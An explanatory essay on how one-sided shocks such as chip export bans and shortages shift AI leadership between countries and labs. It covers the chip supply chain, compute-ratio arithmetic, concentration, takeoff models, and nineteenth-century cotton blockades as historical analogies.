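# Asymmetric disruptions: shocks that change who leads in AI

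## What an asymmetric disruption is, and what it means to lead in AI

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, and a war, an export ban or an earthquake can cut off their supply. Suppose one country buys two million AI chips a year and its rival buys one million. If an earthquake halves the supply of both, the first country gets one million and the second gets 500,000. Both build AI more slowly, but the first still has twice as many chips. If an export ban halves only the rival's supply, the first country has four times as many. If the ban instead halves only the first country's supply, each country gets one million.

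The export ban is an asymmetric disruption, a shock that changes one actor's capacity to develop AI more than its rival's. The earthquake is a common shock, which changes every actor's capacity in about the same proportion. An actor can be a country, a company or a single laboratory.

Most real events combine common and asymmetric shocks. The chip shortage of 2026 was widespread, but it hurt some buyers more than others. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, the main manufacturer reportedly turned down requests for more capacity even from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's chip output for the year from four million to three million, and academic researchers risked losing access to computing power that rich companies could still afford.

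One reason for such unevenness is that some actors depend more than others on whatever has become scarce. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023), a study of American supply chains, distinguishes the links that expose a country to disruption from the shocks that cause it. The same shock does more damage where exposure is greater. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so even a shock not aimed at China could set it back more than the United States.

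A shortage can also turn one side's loss into the other's gain. In March 2026, uncertainty over export rules stalled Nvidia's sales to China of an older chip, the H200. Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. CNAS cites the episode in arguing against exports to China, and calls the allocation of chips zero-sum. Allocation is zero-sum only while factories are full. If the manufacturer had spare capacity, it could have filled the American orders anyway, and losing the Chinese orders would have meant fewer chips made.

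### The supply chain of an AI chip

Chips matter so much here because they supply compute, the computing power available to train, run and experiment with AI models. Some steps in making chips are chokepoints, which means they have so few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly switch to another.

| Step | Leading firms | Country | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | In the design software |
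| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Yes |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Yes |
| Server assembly | Foxconn | Taiwan | No, several rivals |
| Data centre | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | United States | No, but electricity can run short |

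**Design.** Engineers first draw the chip's circuits. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's designs accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, as does Huawei in China, so buyers have some choice. Designers have less choice of electronic design automation software, which IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* describes as necessary for designing AI chips and checking the designs. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, lists this software among the industry's critical chokepoints and names two American suppliers, Cadence and Synopsys.

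**Lithography.** Most chip designers send their designs to another company's fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers. A lithography machine in the fab uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print smaller features, and ASML is the only company that makes them. According to MacroPolo, one machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. A fab without EUV can use older machines to print a single layer in several passes, but it then makes fewer chips per day at a higher cost.

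**Fabrication.** The fab turns the wafer into many logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan. CNAS reports that a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so money alone cannot add capacity quickly. For a while, AI companies could easily get more of the existing capacity by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, because four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. This had begun to get harder by late 2025, when TSMC was running the production lines for its newest AI chips at or above their planned capacity.

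**Memory.** A logic die can only work as fast as data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. It is also the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts memory at about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted most of them, and three main producers remain.

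**Packaging.** TSMC then mounts the logic dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of short connections between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit the connections closely enough. The four American designers used 80–85% of this advanced packaging capacity in 2025 by one Epoch AI estimate and over 90% by another, leaving little for anyone else.

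**Servers and data centres.** An assembler such as Foxconn combines the finished chips with ordinary processors and networking equipment to make servers. The servers go into data centres, which need cooling and a lot of electricity. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone.

Output grows only as fast as the slowest step, and the slowest step keeps changing. Packaging held production back in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory did so later in 2025. Many companies building data centres in those two years were short of electricity before they were short of chips. The effect of a shock therefore depends on when it happens. If a fire destroys a tenth of the world's packaging capacity while packaging is the slowest step, the world makes about a tenth fewer AI chips. If memory is the slowest step and packaging has spare capacity,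 the same fire may barely reduce output.

### Four meanings of a lead

People who say that a country or company "leads in AI" can mean at least four different things.

The most familiar way to lead in AI is to have the best model. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, Epoch AI found that American developers built every frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. But Stanford University researchers judged in their AI Index for 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). The two sources disagree about who was ahead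 in 2025. They disagree less about the size of the gap, since a difference of a few percent in scores can still take months to make up.

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of them have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough hint about the national gap.

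Measuring a lead in months is hard because scores rise in jumps, when companies release new models. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 140 in January and one that scores 150 in July, and the follower releases one that scores 145 in December. The follower is 11 months behind the leader's January model and five months behind its July model. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 145 in mid-April, which puts the follower about eight months behind. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 sets out these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitted lines.

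Strictly, a lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, but the figures above measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The two numbers match only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did, and a one-sided shock can change how fast the follower improves.

The second kind of lead is in the amount of compute owned. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures theoretical speed and leaves out differences in memory and software. The American lead is far wider in compute than in models. Chinese companies owned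 just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data it uses on Chinese systems as a lower bound.

The third kind of lead is in reachable compute, which is the compute a company can use, whether or not it owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI noted that, as of April 2026, American rules also generally allowed Chinese companies to rent compute in data centres outside China, subject to some restrictions. Rented compute is easier to lose than owned compute, because a provider can end the contract or a government can forbid it. Owners, however, cannot devote all their compute to frontier models. Google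 divides its chips among its AI laboratory, products such as search and advertising, and paying cloud customers. Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

The fourth is the ability to make chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. Huawei's best chip performs about half as many operations per second as the H100, so Epoch AI places it roughly four years behind. China can be four years behind in chips but only months behind in models because its laboratories also use foreign chips that are bought, smuggled or rented, and because better algorithms can make up for some missing hardware.

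An actor can lead by one of these measures and be far behind by another. Taiwan makes the chips for nearly every leading model but has produced no frontier model. The United States has the best models and the most compute, but it relies on Taiwanese factories for most of its AI chips, even though TSMC has begun production in Arizona. Amazon and Microsoft own a great deal of compute, yet their in-house laboratories appear to be well behind Google's, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete at the frontier on rented machines. The effect of a shock therefore depends on which kind of lead it hits. A ban on selling lithography machines limits chipmaking and may take years to affect models, while a ban on cloud rental can cut off compute within days.

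### What a shock can change

Changes in the lead, concentration and race pressure are worth following in both a cotton blockade and a ban on chip sales, even though the two shocks seem to have little in common.

Concentration is the share of the world's compute or frontier capability that a few actors hold. It has been rising without any dramatic shock. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Concentration and the lead can change independently. For example, a shortage that drives small laboratories out of the market raises concentration even if the gap between the two front-runners stays the same.

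Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or accept more risk because a rival may get there first. A laboratory with a six-month lead can spend three months testing a new model for dangerous behaviour and still release it first, but a laboratory with a two-month lead cannot. A shock that sets back the follower might therefore give the leader time to be careful, but it might also convince the follower that it has to cut corners to catch up. No index measures race pressure as the Epoch index measures capability, so the evidence has to come from what companies and governments delay, what they rush, and how they justify it.

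Takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capability grows much faster than before. During takeoff, a lead of a given number of months is a larger gap in capability. If progress runs at four times its earlier pace, a six-month lead equals two years of progress at the earlier pace. A shock that adds or removes a few months of lead would therefore matter far more during takeoff than before it.

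## How a one-sided shock changes a lead: the arithmetic

A shock can slow both rivals down, and it can move them closer together or further apart. Algebra can separate these two effects, and it works best on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For example, according to Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, one operation with 2025 algorithms may do the work of ten with 2020 algorithms. A laboratory can therefore double its effective compute by doubling its chips or by finding algorithms that need half as many chips for the same work.

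### Slowdown and reordering

Let *a* be the natural logarithm of the factor by which a shock multiplies the leader's effective compute, and *b* the same for the follower. Losses are negative, gains are positive, and no change is zero. Halving, for example, gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Logarithms let us add the effects of separate changes, such as losing chips and improving algorithms, so a halving and a doubling cancel out.

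The mean, (*a* + *b*) / 2, measures the slowdown, and the difference, *a* − *b*, measures the reordering, or how far the ratio between the two rivals has moved.

| Shock | *a* | *b* | Slowdown | Reordering | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose half | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Only the follower loses half | 0 | −0.69 | −0.35 | +0.69 | Doubles |
| Only the leader loses half | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.69 | Halves |
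| Leader loses 10%, follower 40% | −0.11 | −0.51 | −0.31 | +0.41 | Rises by half |

Most real shocks look like the last row, with some slowdown and some reordering.

The mean counts both rivals equally, whatever their size, so anyone who wants to know how much AI development the world has lost needs the total as well. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute. The pair's total falls by less than 5% if the follower loses half its compute and by 45% if the leader loses half, but the mean is −0.35 in both cases.

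### From a ratio to months

If the follower's effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level follows from the ratio:

lead in months = 12 × ln(leader's effective compute / follower's) / ln(follower's yearly growth factor)

Suppose the leader has eight times as much effective compute as the follower, whose effective compute grows ninefold a year. The lead is then ln 8 / ln 9 = 2.08 / 2.20 years, or about 11 months.

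The ninefold figure is approximate, but it is close to recent growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. Davidson's report estimates that algorithmic improvements add roughly another doubling each year. Multiplied together, these rates give about eightfold growth a year.

If a shock now halves the leader's effective compute, the ratio falls to 4 and the lead to under eight months, a loss of about four months. Every halving of the ratio shortens the lead by the time the follower needs to double its effective compute.

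A four-month setback matters more between companies than between countries. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind 1.58 million. With equally good algorithms and ninefold growth, OpenAI would lead by about two weeks, and losing half its compute would put it about three months behind. The ranges around the two estimates overlap, so OpenAI may not have been ahead. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) puts the American advantage over China in installed AI compute at more than tenfold in late 2025. If the United States lost half its compute, it would still have more than five times as much as China.

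A shock can also change the lead by slowing the follower's growth. If the ratio stays at 8 but the follower's growth falls from ninefold to fourfold a year, the lead stretches from 11 months to 18. The follower keeps all its chips but takes longer to grow eightfold.

If the leader slows to fourfold growth as well, the ratio stays at 8 and the lead stays at 18 months. Even a common shock can therefore lengthen a lead measured in time, but only if it slows growth. An earthquake that destroys half of each side's chips leaves the lead at 11 months if both then grow as fast as before. If only the follower slows and the leader keeps growing ninefold, the ratio reaches 18 after a year and the lead reaches 25 months.

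Published estimates of a lead would lag behind these changes, because they are usually based on the leader's past growth. On the day both rivals slow down, such an estimate would still be 11 months. It would take another year and a half to reach 18 months.

A chip shortage may slow growth by more than the loss of compute alone would, because it can also slow progress in algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a general slowdown in which algorithmic progress depends on compute, since researchers need chips to run experiments.

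During takeoff, growth could be much faster. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post about his report, Davidson guesses that the effective compute used in training runs will probably grow more than fivefold a year, and could grow a hundredfold. At a ratio of 8, the lead would be about 15 months with fivefold growth and about five months with hundredfold. The formula can also convert a lead in months to a ratio. *AI 2027*, a takeoff scenario, places the rivals of its fictional leading company three to nine months behind. A nine-month lead means a ratio of about 5 if the follower grows ninefold a year, and about 32 if it grows a hundredfold.

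### What the formula leaves out

**Stock and supply.** An export ban reduces the number of chips a country receives each year, but the country keeps the chips it already has. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the installed stock of Nvidia's AI chips at about 12.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with another 16.4 million to come in 2026. Halving the 2026 supply would have made the stock at the end of that year 28% smaller than planned, while halving it for only three months would have made the stock about 7% smaller. A supply shock therefore has little effect on a lead if it is short but a large effect if it lasts, because new chips soon outnumber old ones.

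The same distinction explains why estimates of the American advantage over China vary widely. Phillips-Robins reports that American firms were set to make at least 50 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2026, adjusted for performance. That is a ratio of yearly production, while the tenfold advantage is a ratio of installed stock, which includes the foreign chips China has bought.

When supply is short, denying chips to one buyer diverts them to another. In IFP's example, factories make eight chips. If China buys none, American buyers get six and buyers in partner countries get two. If China buys four and the factories cannot make more, American buyers get three and partner countries get one. (IFP's text gives partner countries two, but that would make nine chips.) If the factories can make enough extra chips to cover China's purchases, buyers elsewhere lose nothing.

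In the notation above, a ban imposed while factories have spare capacity lowers *b* and leaves *a* unchanged. If factories are full, the ban also raises *a*. IFP calculated the effects for 2026 in several scenarios. In one, China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, and the United States obtains 4.0 times as much new compute as China if factories have spare capacity, or 3.3 times as much if they are full. With a complete ban and no smuggling, the United States obtains 31 times as much in either case.

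With full factories, the ban raises the ratio from 3.3 to 31, and diversion accounts for little of that increase. China's yearly supply falls by 87%, making *b* about −2.05, while the American supply rises by about 20%, making *a* about +0.18. The changes differ in size because the diverted chips are most of what China would have received but a small part of what the United States receives. This example also shows a weakness of the mean, which is −0.94 and suggests a severe slowdown even though the world makes as many chips as before. IFP argues for the ban, and its scenarios rest on assumed purchases, but the imbalance would hold for any follower that starts with a small supply.

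Buyers can also get around a ban. Phillips-Robins expects that if the United States sold China only a few hundred thousand H200 chips, many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise smuggle in or use remotely. By the same reasoning, refusing to sell those chips would reduce the number available to Chinese developers by less than a few hundred thousand.

**Diffusion of ideas.** The formula assumes that each rival's effective compute depends only on its own work, but researchers publish papers, change jobs and copy each other's products. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every year and the follower learns each of the leader's methods six months late. The leader's algorithms are then at most 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's, however little research the follower does. The rest of the leader's advantage has to come from hardware. If a shock disrupts the leader's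 research, the follower has less to copy and also slows down six months later, so the one-sided shock becomes closer to a common one.

**Adaptation.** A rival that has lost chips has more reason to find ways of doing without them. Economists call this directed technical change, the shift of invention toward saving or replacing an input that has become scarce. In his report, Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings in algorithmic efficiency. On that basis, a laboratory that lost half its chips could make up for them by raising its cumulative research spending by about 74%. The estimate is only a loose guide to one laboratory, because Davidson fitted it to the whole field and calls one of its inputs shaky. The laboratory would also have fewer chips for the experiments this research requires.

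Adaptation can make the long-run effect of a shock the opposite of the short-run effect. The ratio again starts at 8, with both rivals growing ninefold a year. A ban halves the follower's effective compute, which raises the ratio to 16. If scarcity then pushes the follower into better algorithms, and it grows 13.5-fold a year while the leader continues at ninefold, the ratio returns to 8 after about 21 months. From then on, the follower is closer than it would have been without the ban. This depends on two conditions, either of which could easily fail: the follower has to find enough other chips for its hardware to grow as fast as it did before the ban, and the leader has to not copy the better algorithms.

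Selling chips to China would give it more compute now, but could also weaken its chip industry later. According to Phillips-Robins, the Trump administration's case for the sales is that Nvidia will take customers from Chinese chipmakers and deprive them of the revenue they need to improve.

### Concentration before and after a shock

The lead formula compares two rivals. When there are more, a shock can also change concentration, which is commonly measured with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of each actor's share of the total. A monopoly scores 1, and five equal actors score 0.2. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same concentration.

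Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. Its median estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents, are 1.74 for OpenAI, 1.58 for Google DeepMind, 1.19 for Anthropic, 1.00 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 for SpaceXAI. The table applies hypothetical shocks to these estimates.

| Case | Index | Equivalent number of equal laboratories |
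|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.222 | 4.5 |
| All five lose half | 0.222 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI loses half | 0.219 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic loses half, and nobody uses the chips | 0.237 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic loses half, and OpenAI gets the chips | 0.258 | 3.9 |

Halving the compute of the largest laboratory hardly changes the index, because the second largest takes its place, but halving Anthropic's compute raises it. Diversion more than doubles that rise, because it moves the chips from a mid-sized laboratory to the largest one. This is a bigger effect than diversion had between the United States and China. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so another customer could plausibly take over the chips it lost.

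An outside observer might not notice such a change. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and at the top of that range the index would be 0.245 with no shock. The result also depends on whether one assigns compute to the company that owns it or the laboratory that uses it. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, and its frontier laboratory used perhaps a third of that.

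### Rivals in models of takeoff

Several researchers have built mathematical models that forecast AI takeoff from compute and research. Three of the most detailed follow a single frontier and include no trailing developers, so they are poorly suited to testing a one-sided shock.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model tracks the largest training run in the world. At each step, it multiplies algorithmic efficiency, operations per dollar and the dollars spent on that run. The result determines what share of human tasks AI can perform, and the automation of research then speeds up the next step. The model includes the share of the world's chips used in the largest run, which is a kind of concentration, but it does not track the second-largest run. Davidson lists as a limitation that he did not model why anyone invests. Spending rises at assumed rates once the world "wakes up" to what AI can do, so the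 model cannot represent a follower that spends more because it has fallen behind.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. A single benevolent planner decides how much to save and how much to invest in chips, research and everything else, to maximize the value of a representative consumer's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. It acknowledges that the model therefore cannot capture how market concentration might lead companies to hold back a new capability or rush it out. An optional setting allows for research that benefits more than those who pay for it, but a model with one decision-maker has no rivals to benefit. The model also leaves out directed technical change, because economic incentives can affect when a task is automated but not the order in which tasks are automated.

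The third model comes closer to a race because it describes one company. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the compute and staff of the leading AI project to predict when that project will automate its coding, then its research. A shock to the leader can be entered as slower growth in those inputs, which delays the predicted dates. When the developers lowered their projections for the leading project's compute and workforce, the predicted date for AI to match the best human programmers became about a year later. But the model does not predict whether a rival would get there first. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, expects real companies to have smaller leads than the fictional one in *AI 2027*, but he gives this as his own view, not as a result of the model.

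None of the three can show a change in who leads. Suppose a ban moves a million chips from Chinese buyers to American ones. The world total stays the same, so a model of the whole world, given only that total, produces the same forecast with or without the ban. A model of the leading project would show the leader speeding up but not the follower falling back.

One workaround is to run the AI Futures Model twice, once with each rival's compute and staff, and take the gap between the two dates as the lead. This would capture a shock's effect on each rival separately, but each run would ignore the other rival. The follower would never copy the leader's algorithms, and neither side would cut its safety testing short because the other was close.

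## Cotton under blockade: France after 1806 and Britain after 1861

Mathematical models of AI takeoff leave out how one rival adapts when a shock hits it harder than the other. Economists have measured such adaptation in the cotton industry, where two nineteenth-century wars interrupted trade for reasons that had little to do with cotton machinery. From 1806, Napoleon's ban on British goods shielded French spinners, who were far behind the British, from cheap British yarn, and the French expanded their machine spinning. In 1861, the American Civil War cut Britain off from most of its raw cotton, and the British redesigned their machines to use cotton from India.

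Wars provide better evidence than ordinary trade policy because a government that protects an industry may have picked one that would have succeeded anyway. Napoleon's blockade was meant to ruin Britain, and it helped French cotton spinners by accident.

### France builds the leader's industry

In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France each spun about three million pounds of cotton yarn a year. British inventors then built machines that could spin many threads at once. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, an early type, and France had 900. Just before the blockade, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

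The French had the designs for spinning machines. Their government sent industrial spies to Britain and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. But French spinners lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by running machines and cannot easily write down. Until 1843, Britain banned the export of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers. French spinners could have learned by practice, but they blamed British competition for keeping them out of the market.

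In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, the economist Réka Juhász (2018) studied what happened when the blockade weakened British competition more in some French regions than in others. Napoleon's navy was too weak to close British ports, so he closed continental ports to British goods. His troops could often police the North Sea coast, but Britain controlled the Mediterranean, and a Spanish revolt in 1808 opened a land route into southern France. British goods bound for northern France therefore had to take a long detour, while those bound for the south travelled much as before.

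Her working paper of the same title, Juhász (2015), measures the detour. She used the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List to find which ports British ships visited, then calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department. Because sea transport was cheap, she counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average route lengthened from the equivalent of 379 kilometres by land to 1,055. She compared the change in distance with the growth in spindles, the parts that twist the thread, in 88 departments between 1803 and 1812.

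The French Empire had 380,000 mechanised spindles in 1803 and about 1.4 million in 1812. Most of the growth was in the north. The two largest spinning departments were near Lyon in 1803, but by 1812 the two largest were on the northern coast. Mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Juhász ranked departments by how much their route to London had lengthened. A department three-quarters of the way up this ranking added more spinning capacity per person than one a quarter of the way up, and the difference was about as large as the average department's capacity per person in 1812.

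Two comparisons suggest that the north was not already about to industrialise. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on trade with Britain, did not shift in the same way, and neither did cotton spinning between 1794 and 1803, once Juhász allowed for access to large cities. Government favour is also unlikely to explain the shift. Napoleon disliked cotton because it had to come by sea, and in 1810 he offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead.

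Juhász also looked at exports, because growth in protected regions does not prove that French mills could compete at world prices, and new trade barriers kept out British goods after the wars. France went from being a net importer of cotton goods before the wars to a net exporter by the end of the blockade. The regional comparison cannot show how much the blockade added to French spinning as a whole, because some of the north's gain may have come at the south's expense. But as late as 1850, the only other country on the Continent with a level of cotton spinning comparable to France's was Belgium, which had also been part of the Empire.

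The regional pattern outlasted the blockade. Each extra spindle that protection gave a department in 1812 led to two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Over the same period, the national total grew from about one million to almost five million. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the change in distance is a fairly weak predictor of capacity in the smaller territory that France kept after 1815. The wider economic benefit faded sooner. Protected regions had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but Juhász found no clear difference from 1896 onwards.

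But France did not overtake Britain. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the economic-history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) cites estimates that a French spinning worker in the late 1850s produced about 40% as much as a British one, roughly the British level of 1830. French cotton goods cost about 25% more, even though French wages were more than a third lower.

Pseudoerasmus suspects that protection was partly to blame. France banned British textiles until 1860, so its mills had little reason to replace old machines. Low wages may also have contributed, since they made hand-powered machines cheaper to keep using. Juhász agreed that France could not compete with Britain in cloth, but replied that without the blockade it would probably not have moved into factory production so early. Both can be right, because the blockade gave France a large industry decades before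 most of the Continent had one but did not make it as efficient as Britain's.

### Britain replaces a missing input

In 1860, the United States supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton and India supplied 17%. When the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. The British cotton industry's output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked shorter hours. India's share of British cotton imports rose to 34% in 1861 and 74% in 1862.

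Indian cotton was hard to use in machines made for American cotton. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, which were short and easily damaged. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase its weight, and exporters pressed the cotton into tight bales for the long voyage. Gins removed the seeds, openers and scutchers loosened and cleaned the fibres, and carding machines removed the remaining dirt.

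In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, Walker Hanlon (2015) tested whether inventors turned to these machines when American cotton became scarce. According to his 2014 draft, he collected patents from about 1,500 printed pages and sorted them by the British Patent Office's categories. He then compared the three kinds of machine with 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning fibre.

Before the war, the three accounted for about 4–6% of the patents in this group. Their share passed 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Relative to the other technologies, patents for them roughly tripled. Many patents are worthless, so Hanlon also did a separate count of those whose owners paid a fee to renew them after three years. Fewer than one in five were renewed. These patents also increased, though the statistical evidence is weaker because there are so few.

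The new designs reached the factories quickly. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow sold no gins before the war, then went through four designs in four years. It also took orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 but only 15.5–17.9% in 1866–68.

Early in the war, Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton, as one would expect when much more of it was on the market. Its relative price began to recover in October 1862 and was back to its pre-war level in 1863, although Indian cotton was still far more plentiful than American. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American, but their relative prices mostly stayed low. Inventors had largely ignored them because supplies were small. The contrast suggests that better machines had made Indian cotton more valuable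 to spinners.

The price recovery began before gin patents peaked. Hanlon argues that this was possible because many improved openers and carding machines already existed, and merchants could store cotton for up to a year in the expectation of better machines. He cannot rule out that machine makers learned by making more equipment for Indian cotton, without first directing their research at it.

### When inventors turn to the substitute

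Hanlon's study is based on the theory of directed technical change, in which inventors do not always respond to scarcity by looking for ways to save the scarce input. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identifies two opposing forces. The price effect encourages inventions for the scarce input, because goods made with it sell for more. The market size effect encourages inventions for the abundant input, because more people will buy machines that use it.

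Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily buyers can switch between the two inputs. Suppose the supply of Indian cotton, relative to American, is multiplied by *s*. In the model, its relative price is at first multiplied by *s*^(−1/σ). In the long run, after inventors have responded, the stock of machine designs for Indian cotton, relative to American, is multiplied by *s*^(σ−1), and the relative price is *s*^(σ−2) times its original level. The table shows what happens if *s* is 4.

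| σ | Relative price at first | Relative stock of designs later | Relative price later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 16 | 4 |

Inventors favour the scarce input if σ is below 1 and the abundant one if it is above 1. At 2, their work exactly restores the original relative price, and above 2 it makes the abundant input relatively more expensive than before. Hanlon cites an earlier estimate of 1.96 for Indian and American cotton, which fits the price recovery he found. His own estimate is above 5.5, but it is imprecise.

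These are long-run results, and the war lasted only four years. Inventors may have responded so strongly because they expected the shortage to outlast the war. By 1862, some people in the cotton trade believed that the American South would never grow as much cotton without slavery.

British production recovered almost immediately after the war, even though imports of American cotton stayed low until 1870. Britain remained competitive for decades. Pseudoerasmus notes that Lancashire, the centre of the British industry, could still make cotton goods more cheaply than New England in 1904. Hanlon's results do not show that the new machines preserved Britain's lead, because he compares types of cotton rather than countries. Foreign mills bought British machines too, and he suggests that mills in Japan, China, India and continental Europe may have gained more from the inventions because they used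 more Indian cotton.

### From cotton to chips

Like the Napoleonic blockade, American controls on chip sales to China remove a foreign competitor from part of the home market. This gives Chinese chipmakers customers and a chance to learn, but the customers pay for it. During the blockade, machine-spun yarn in one northern French department cost two to three times the pre-blockade London price, which hurt weavers. Chinese AI laboratories are in the weavers' position because they need chips to build models. A ban could therefore help China catch up in chipmaking while it falls further behind in AI models.

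Chipmaking is also much harder to enter than cotton spinning. An early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most French mills probably still used hand-powered machines during the wars. Many new firms could start up, so they accounted for most of the growth in the first years. An EUV lithography machine costs more than $150 million. Chinese engineers can gain experience on older equipment but not on EUV machines, which they cannot buy. Much of the French Empire already had the other conditions for a cotton industry, and Juhász warns that protection is a blunt tool where such conditions are missing.

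In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász also cautioned against using her study to justify protection today. Multinational companies can now move people and technology between countries, so a country may be able to catch up without shutting out imports. That caution applies less to advanced chips, since export controls restrict some of this movement. She added that the argument for protection works only for countries behind the technological frontier, which would exclude the United States in chip design but perhaps not in chip manufacturing.

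The length of the supply chain also matters. French spinners needed machines, workers and raw cotton, and they could get all three, even if raw cotton became expensive. AI chips depend on several chokepoints, so a protected market for Chinese processors helps little if there is not enough memory to go with them.

AI is also advancing faster than cotton spinning did. During Britain's early mechanisation, the price of fine cotton yarn fell to about a tenth of its earlier level in ten years, which was extraordinary at the time. A leading AI laboratory's effective compute, growing ninefold a year, increases tenfold in just over one year. French spinners took nine years to almost quadruple their capacity, and British patents for Indian-cotton machinery took about two years to peak. An AI developer that made no progress for two years while it adapted would fall two years further behind a rival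 that kept its pace, which is more than three times Epoch AI's average gap between American and Chinese models.

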